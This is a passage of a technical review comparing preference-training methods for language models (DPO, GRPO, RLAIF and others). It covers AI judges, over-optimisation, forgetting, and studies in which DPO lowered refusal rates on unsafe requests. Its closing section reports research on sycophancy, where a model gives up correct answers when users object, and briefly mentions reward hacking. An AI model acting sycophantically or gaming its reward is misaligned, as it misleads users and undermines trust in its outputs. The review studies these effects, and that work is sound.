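| DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

On Math500, refreshing the responses added 5 points to DPO's score, while switching from online DPO to GRPO changed it by 0.6, less than the standard error. The responses can be somewhat out of date, since refreshing them only every 100 steps still gave 58.9%. This agrees with the finding that slight shuffling is harmless. On general instructions, DPO and GRPO differed more, but which one did better depended on the benchmark.

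Two details complicate the comparison in the table. The paper's formula for GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation that gives standard GRPO its unusual objective. In some DPO runs, the reference policy moved along with the policy, which weakens the KL penalty over time. Keeping the reference fixed in online maths training made the responses collapse to very short ones. Part of the benefit of "online" training may therefore come from the moving reference.

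Iterated DPO may have failed at programming because of how Xu and colleagues obtained the responses. For APPS, they had the base model write five programs per problem and, when none worked, used a correct human solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Those solutions may have been unlike anything the policy would write. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems with no working program and refreshed the responses far more often, so Xu and colleagues' "iterated" run was closer to Lanchantin and colleagues' offline run.

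Together, these experiments indicate that most of the gap is due to fresh samples. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment, which used DPO's loss both online and offline, supports the same conclusion.

### When fresh samples hurt

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the benefit of training on a model's own responses depends on the starting model. The researchers trained three models with one round of DPO, either on responses from a public dataset or on the model's own responses, and used the same AI judge for both. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

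| Starting model | Before | Change with existing responses | Change with own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B, SFT only | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Zephyr gained more from existing responses in the first round but more from its own in the second. After one round on existing responses, a second round on its own responses added 12.5 points, bringing it to 33.3%, while a second round on existing responses added 3.0. Two rounds on its own responses brought it to only about 19%.

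Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, a model needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and in the second it needs high-quality ones. They also propose a measure that estimates a model's stage from its probabilities, because the stages would explain little if they could only be identified by seeing which data works better. A simpler explanation, which also fits Zephyr, is that a weak model seldom writes a good response, so comparing its own responses mainly teaches it which of two poor ones is less bad.

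The quality of the judge matters too. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small language model as the judge and a version of DPO that gives more weight to the judge's confident choices. With Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, this method worked consistently better offline than online. The paper's explanation is that the offline responses resemble those the judge was trained on, but the policy's new responses do not.

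The loss can also reverse the effect of online training. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Online DPO beat offline DPO on all five measures, by 3 to 19 points. SFT did much better offline, because the preferred images in the dataset were generally better than the ones the model generated quickly during training. SFT trains the model to imitate its examples, so the examples need to be good, whereas DPO learns from the difference between two responses, which can be informative even when both are mediocre.

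Another reason to stay offline is that generating long attempts during training is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) chose offline DPO for this reason when training research agents, models that search for information over many steps. It had the SFT model attempt each task several times, then paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a similar compromise, in which developers generate a batch of the policy's own responses in advance and mix it with older data. The label "offline" would cover both of these methods, as well as training on a dataset that other people wrote years earlier.

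### Seventeen algorithms and three families

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms, by the paper's own count, in more than 3,500 training runs. All the runs started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. The researchers searched over three settings for each algorithm and ran DPO online, with new preferences during training.

They divide the algorithms into three families: classic reinforcement learning with a reward model, direct preference methods, and sampling methods, which generate several responses and learn from the best. The table shows how often a larger model, Gemma 7B, preferred the trained model's response to the SFT model's.

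| Algorithm | Family | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Classic | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Classic | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | Direct | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | Direct | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | Sampling | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | Classic | 58% | 59% |
| SLiC | Direct | 48% | 52% |
| Deep Q-networks | Classic | 35% | 42% |

Best-of-N cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several responses, and deep Q-networks estimate the value of each possible next token. The paper names IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and Best-of-N as the consistent leaders, so every family has at least one. On summaries, the family averages range from 56% to 64.5%, while results within the classic family range from 35% to 75%. An algorithm's family is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do. This is less surprising for online DPO and REINFORCE, because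 both learn from the policy's current responses.

IPO barely beat the SFT model on dialogue, so "consistent" is too strong a word for it. The implementation may be the reason. The best settings listed for IPO on dialogue and for DPO on summaries have a β of 0. In the usual formulas, that would make IPO's target infinite and stop DPO from learning anything, so β must mean something else in this code.

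The measurements are also rough. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 69% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the leaders on summaries can't be ranked. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%, but it is probably more accurate on some pairs than on others, and nobody knows whether that favours particular algorithms. If its mistakes were random, even a model that always wrote the better response would win only about 70% of comparisons, and GRPO's 75% would be partly luck. The best learning rate was usually the lowest tested, so a wider search could change the order, and so could a larger model.

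### How an AI judge makes a label

*Constitutional AI* has a model revise its own responses before a model judges any. The first model answered a harmful request, critiqued its answer based on one of a set of principles, and rewrote the answer. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. This new model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better followed a given principle. Anthropic trained a single preference model on the resulting labels and human comparisons for helpfulness.

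In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give the judge model instructions, the prompt and two numbered responses. The judge often writes out its reasoning before choosing. The researchers then take the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to 1. If the results are 0.6 and 0.4, the label is a 60% preference for the first response.

Many judges favour a response because of its position, and this bias is stronger in smaller judges. Lee and colleagues therefore ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and average the results. If the warm reply to the nervous user gets 90% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its label is 70%.

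### Human and AI labels under the same training

Crowdworkers preferred the model from *Constitutional AI* to models trained on earlier human labels for harm, but more had changed than the switch from human to AI judges. The earlier labellers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, whereas Anthropic told crowdworkers in the new comparison to prefer the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The new model was also first trained on the rewritten answers. Part of its advantage could therefore come from the new instructions or this initial training.

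Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from a larger PaLM 2 model, using the same response pairs, the same small PaLM 2 policy and the same version of REINFORCE in both cases. Human evaluators then compared the finished policies.

| Measure | SFT | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of SFT | | 73% | 71% |
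| Helpful replies preferred to those of SFT | | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless replies | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier dataset, so the large difference in harmlessness may reflect what that dataset's workers were asked to do more than how people in general judge harmlessness.

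How the judgement reaches the policy also made a difference. When the judge was the same size as the policy, evaluators preferred summaries from direct RLAIF, which has no reward model, over those from ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time. This may be partly because a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the judgements were needed. Many open models of the time learned from GPT-3.5's answers in SFT and then from GPT-4's judgements, so the gains from the second stage might simply reflect GPT-4's greater ability. The researchers fine-tuned several base models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and skipped the preference stage. These models matched or beat those trained in both stages. When GPT-4 supplied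 both the answers and the judgements, the preference stage added little or nothing.

In another test, they swapped two models' preference data. Mistral 7B scored 71.1% after training on comparisons that included its own responses and 68.5% after training on comparisons that included Llama 7B's. Llama 7B scored 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model affected the score far more than the source of the responses did. But this is a weak test of the source's effect, because the other response in every pair came from the stronger teacher model.

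The models used in these two papers are now outdated. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) summarises later work as showing that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. It also warns that an AI judge can distort the objective because of bias, overconfidence or unfamiliar responses.

### Programs, rubrics and rating scales

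Programs are the strictest judges, but they can check only some tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same model with online DPO under two judges:

| Judge and prompts | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Program, maths problems | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Reward model, general requests | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% |

GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval 2 here, while an older GPT-4 judged it for the earlier table. Every row uses the same loss, yet Math500 scores differ by almost 24 points. The prompts changed along with the reward model, so they could also have caused the drop in maths. Training on both gave nearly the full benefit of each.

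The order of training also mattered. A model trained on maths first and then with the reward model scored 33.3% on Math500. With the order reversed, it scored 54.7%, and its AlpacaEval score rose to 71.9%.

Rubrics are meant for tasks that no program can check. A developer writes a list of criteria, a language model scores the response on each, and the combined score becomes the reward. The criteria are explicit, but the scores still depend on the model's judgement. Lambert describes rubrics as an extension of earlier methods of collecting AI preferences.

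An experiment by Ivison and colleagues comes close to testing this idea. The UltraFeedback dataset gives each response an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They built one set of preferences from the overall scores and another from the average of the separate scores, then trained with DPO on each. The overall scores gave an average benchmark result of 60.3, and the averaged scores gave 61.0. The 0.7-point difference is small, but it equals PPO's average lead over DPO in the same paper, and it came from combining one judge's scores differently.

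Even a single judge can give conflicting answers in different formats. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) asked humans and AI models to rate responses separately and also to rank them in pairs. For both kinds of judge, the ratings disagreed with the rankings in 60% of comparisons. Guessing between two responses would produce 50% disagreement, so the figure presumably includes pairs with equal ratings. The feedback format also affected which trained model looked better in the evaluation. KTO's good/bad labels and DPO's comparisons could therefore lead to different models even if one person supplied both.

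### Errors that a shared objective passes on

Suppose an AI judge likes responses written in its own style and adds a bonus $b(x,y)$ to the reward they deserve. The ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+b(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

RLHF learns the judge's bonus in its reward model, and DPO learns it in its implicit reward. Because the two methods are equivalent, both end at the same wrong policy. More labels from the same judge only make the policy fit the bonus more accurately.

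Random mistakes behave differently. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives the nervous user the warm reply under two kinds of error, starting from the original rewards:

| Judge's error | Warm reply, β = 1 | Warm reply, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| Picks the wrong reply at random in 10% of cases | 35% | 99.8% |
| Adds 1 to the blunt reply for its style | 20% | 20% |
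| Adds 2 to the blunt reply for its style | 8% | Under 0.1% |

A lower β almost cancels the random mistakes, but it makes a large enough bias worse. This difference matters because *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that people often describe human feedback as noisy with little bias, and calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias". That description oversimplifies, since a group of people can share a bias too. Reversing the order of the responses removes a preference for position but not a preference for style, because the style moves with the response.

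In two of the experiments above, biases of this kind persisted when the method changed. Training on Chatbot Arena votes made Tülu 2 less safe under both DPO and PPO. The researchers suggest that the voters generally preferred more toxic responses. The reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used for general instructions favoured long responses, and the policies' responses grew longer during both online and semi-online training.

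Sharma and colleagues deliberately used one model as both judge and evaluator, to give RLAIF its best chance. This makes a preference for the judge's own style harder to detect. If GPT-4 gives higher scores to text that resembles its own, models trained on its judgements would score higher, and models trained to copy its answers might benefit even more. The comparison therefore can't separate better answers from answers that are more like GPT-4's. The human evaluators in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* would be less likely to share that preference.

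### Whether two more axes would repair the taxonomy

A taxonomy by objective puts offline and online DPO in the same category, whoever judges the responses. Adding axes for the source of the responses and the judge, as Song's survey partly does, would at least separate the runs in this section. But some runs with very different results would still share the same labels on those axes.

The label "human judge" covers datasets that produce very different results. Among the datasets that Ivison and colleagues tested with DPO, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes both consist of human comparisons of model responses. Training on the first gave a safety score of 93.1, while training on the second gave 58.1. On the overall average, the synthetic datasets beat the human-labelled ones by only 2.7 points, less than the spread within either group. Knowing who the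 judges were and what instructions they received would be more informative than knowing whether they were human.

The axes also interact. Training on the policy's own responses helped Llama 3 more than training on existing ones, but it helped Zephyr less. With a weak judge, training on fresh responses can work less well than training on old ones. A table with one column for the data and another for the judge can't show these interactions unless it also records how good the starting model was and how well the judge performs on the responses that the policy now writes. The judge's performance changes during training. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data.

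Even a reward model's measured accuracy is useful only if it is measured on the right responses. When Ivison and colleagues gave a 13-billion-parameter reward model more varied training data, its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it did slightly worse, averaging 61.6 instead of 62.2.

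## Differences that benchmark scores do not show

Most comparisons so far rank methods by one number, usually a win rate or accuracy. Two models can get the same score even if only one refuses dangerous requests, or if one has lost skills that the test doesn't cover. Researchers have measured several such properties directly, though mostly on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

### When both responses become less likely

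DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. Suppose a model has three possible replies to a request for help with a crime: two refusals and a harmful answer. A judge prefers the first refusal, and β is 1.

| | Preferred refusal | Rejected refusal | Harmful answer | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
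| Trained policy 1 | 72.7% | 7.3% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Trained policy 2 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.10 |

Both trained policies make the preferred refusal ten times as likely as the rejected one, so their losses are equal. But under the second policy both refusals have become rarer, and the model now usually gives the harmful answer.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Whether this is harmful depends on which responses gain probability. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, judges usually prefer B to A, but B's probability should ideally fall from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better still.

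In their simplest test, Razin and colleagues used DPO on a single prompt to train OLMo-1B to answer "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. They attribute this to the direction of the DPO update. The model represents each word by a vector, and the update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two words' vectors. Because "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

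They then tried to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, a judge model ranked refusals above other responses, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, as in the table above. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama 3 8B from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

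When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations, the same DPO loss raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the rates less. Switching to IPO would probably not prevent the drop, because it gave similar results in the single-prompt tests.

Tang and colleagues' GPO formula at least shows the risk, since no loss in the family depends on the overall level of the two probabilities, but it doesn't show which pairs are dangerous. Song's labels would be the same for the full dataset and the filtered one.

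This experiment does not show that DPO makes large models unsafe, since the biggest model had 8 billion parameters and DPO has often improved general instruction-following. The risk seems greater when few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened maths and reasoning, and points out that only a few responses to such problems are correct.

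### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, a policy can keep raising its reward model's score after its responses have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training another to imitate it. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has a similar problem.

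Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with existing ones. As policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the largest models typically did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

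The researchers fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. An ordinary quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the match confirms the rise and fall but is weak evidence that the two kinds of method go wrong for the same reason.

The loss had some effect. IPO stayed closer to the reference model and over-optimised less, and at 6.9 billion parameters it hardly over-optimised at all. GPO's analysis of large margins predicts this behaviour, but it also predicts a difference between DPO and SLiC, which behaved much alike. β and the stopping point also had large effects, and most taxonomies record neither.

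A developer watching the usual training statistics would struggle to notice the decline. Among models of the same size, accuracy at picking the preferred response was not clearly related to win rate.

Falling probabilities were no guide either, since win rates at first improved while the preferred responses became less likely. Developers often create the reference policy by SFT on those same preferred responses, so they are roughly samples from it, and

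$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The right-hand side is zero at the start and negative after any change to the policy, so some displacement is a normal result of learning.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible result in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Making the preferred responses more likely, or widening the gap in probability between them and the rejected ones, did not reliably improve the models' answers and sometimes made them worse. Models that gave the preferred responses a higher probability remembered facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability wrote more varied text and did better on new prompts.

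They also found two warning signs that need no new labels. One is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next words, which means the model is concentrating on fewer of them. The other is a fall in the total probability of those ten words, which makes odd words more likely to appear.

Researchers were still redesigning the loss in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for penalties that stop the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses from both falling towards zero. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, add one term that rewards a higher probability for the preferred response and another that stops words in the rejected response from becoming too unlikely. They report better results than DPO and SimPO on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, but they used a single setting of each rival method for all models, so tuning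 could account for some of the difference. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that making the first term too strong would do harm.

Over-optimisation became milder as models grew from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, but the 35-billion-parameter model still showed it, so it may not disappear in larger models.

### New subjects and varied answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one subject and tested them on another. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, six methods, and three tasks: summaries (from Reddit posts to news articles), answers to questions (from engineering to cooking), and safety (from cybercrime to violence). For the summaries, GPT-5 nano compared each model's output with a human reference. These are Llama's win rates after SFT and preference training on Reddit data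 alone:

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods are brittle and that GRPO avoids over-specialising, but the gap between Reddit and news scores is a misleading measure of this. DPO and GRPO did almost equally well on news, and DPO's gap is about eight times larger only because it did so much better on Reddit. PPO's gap is negative partly because PPO made the model worse on Reddit than the SFT model it started from. ORPO and KTO did, however, transfer less well than GRPO. On OLMo, after SFT on both subjects, the gaps were much closer, at 20.9 points for DPO and 16.6 for GRPO.

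Changing the training data affected the news scores more than changing the method did. The researchers had a stronger model write news summaries, marked them as preferred to the original human ones, and trained on those pairs. Llama's win rate on news rose to between 78% and 84% with every method except PPO. Of these five methods, SFT scored highest and DPO lowest, and the range of their scores narrowed from 23 points to 5. The offline methods did about as well with a tenth of the new data.

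This improvement came with a loss of variety that the judge's scores did not reflect. The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and scored how much they differed in meaning, with 0 for identical meanings. After training on Reddit data, Llama scored 0.46 with SFT, 0.32 with ORPO and 0.24 with DPO. After training on the stronger model's summaries, the offline methods scored 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of the summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", which was about as common in the stronger model's own summaries but almost never appeared in the human ones.

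Variety therefore depends on both the data and the method, and a taxonomy with an online/offline column would have predicted the right order in this case. The measurement covers one 8-billion-parameter model on one task. *Antislop* (2025) provides some evidence that the loss can matter in larger models too. It trained models of 12 to 70 billion parameters to avoid overused phrases, and DPO reduced their vocabulary variety to between 74% and 92% of its original level. The paper's own method, which adjusts individual words more precisely, left it almost unchanged.

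The losses also differed on the safety task. After SFT on the stronger model's responses, 95.6% of OLMo's replies about violence were safe. Adding DPO on the same synthetic data lowered this to 63.1%, while with KTO and ORPO it stayed above 95%. DPO did not cause a similar drop in Llama. Displacement is one possible cause, but Karouzos and colleagues did not test for it.

### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry or using software tools, either by SFT or by GRPO without a KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. The GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier skills, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs.

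Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own responses and makes wrong answers less likely. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues tested two more methods on the chemistry task. REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones trains on the policy's own responses but learns only from the correct ones, and it retained old skills about as well as GRPO. A simplified SimPO, which makes wrong answers less likely but was trained on other models' right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether the loss used wrong answers.

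The earlier maths example helps explain why. The model initially solves the problem by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10%, and any mixture of the two earns full reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one. Here that policy uses algebra 75% of the time and geometry 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from the start. SFT on demonstrations that all use geometry would also earn full reward, but with a divergence of 2.30.

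The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a toy task with handwritten digits. In the toy task, SFT on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Later results cast doubt on KL divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another, though each comparison included only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning retained more than the SFT model despite having a larger KL divergence.

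Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters forgot more when trained with SFT than with GRPO. Removing GRPO's KL penalty usually made little difference. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training responses at the start of each pass through the data.

The most direct challenge came in November 2026, when Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the reported forgetting comes from choosing SFT settings by their score on the new task alone. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on earlier skills. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen SFT forget most. With different settings, SFT matched GRPO on the new task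 with essentially no forgetting.

Tuning doesn't explain every difference between the methods. Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared many settings for each method. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own responses with guidance from a copy of itself that has seen the demonstration. With losses on earlier skills limited to 3 points, SFT and self-distillation gained about equally on chemistry and tool use, but on US bar exam questions SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5.

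The main findings of Joshi and colleagues also held at 14 billion parameters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from Qwen3 32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma 3 12B than in Qwen3 14B, whose style was closer to the teacher's. A reader could have predicted from the data-source column in *DeepSeekMath* that methods using the policy's own responses forget less, but the column doesn't record the learning rate or how well teacher and student match.

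*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual training questions and found that even with GRPO, models lost the ability to answer some of them during training. Replaying earlier successful answers helped preserve a wider range of solutions.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with users even when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gave up a correct answer after a user objected. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

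In about half of that model's preference pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, as in the developers' method for Olmo 3 Think. The larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. Hardly any of the pairs show sycophancy directly, and only 11 of about 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact. But DPO trains a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, and across thousands of pairs this apparently includes traits that can't be seen in any single pair.

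Blank and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels. DPO on the Qwen pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the reversed ones. They also trained students on 15 other pairs of teachers, and the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

Replacing DPO with KTO, ORPO, SimPO, IPO or either of two versions of APO did not reduce sycophancy. (For IPO, the paper cites a different method with the same initials, so it is unclear which one the researchers ran.) SFT on the preferred responses alone caused less than half of DPO's increase. The use of rejected responses in training therefore mattered, but the choice of preference loss made little difference.

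In Tülu 3, by contrast, DPO slightly reduced sycophancy. Song's taxonomy separates Tülu 3's DPO stage from Olmo 3's, while Raheja and Pochhi's does not. But neither taxonomy would distinguish the Qwen pairs from the same pairs with the labels reversed.

GRPO can also increase or reduce sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports 40 GRPO runs that each emphasised or suppressed a particular value. Sycophancy was above the neutral baseline in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasised a value and below it in all 20 that suppressed one, though most of the individual differences were small relative to their uncertainty. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO with a reward split into separate parts and reduced one form of sycophancy by 15 to 17 points in five models.

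A ranking of methods by sycophancy would depend on how researchers measure it. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained models to reflect the views of particular social groups. On a measure of indirectness, SFT lowered the score in every case and DPO in 48%. On a measure of whether models accept the user's framing of a question, SFT lowered the score in 6% of cases and DPO in 65%.

Blank and colleagues trained only student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on multiple-choice questions. Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the problem may not shrink with size. Their results also don't show whether deception or reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward, would spread through preference data in the same way. Testing this would require training the same model with several losses on the same pairs and measuring those behaviours directly.
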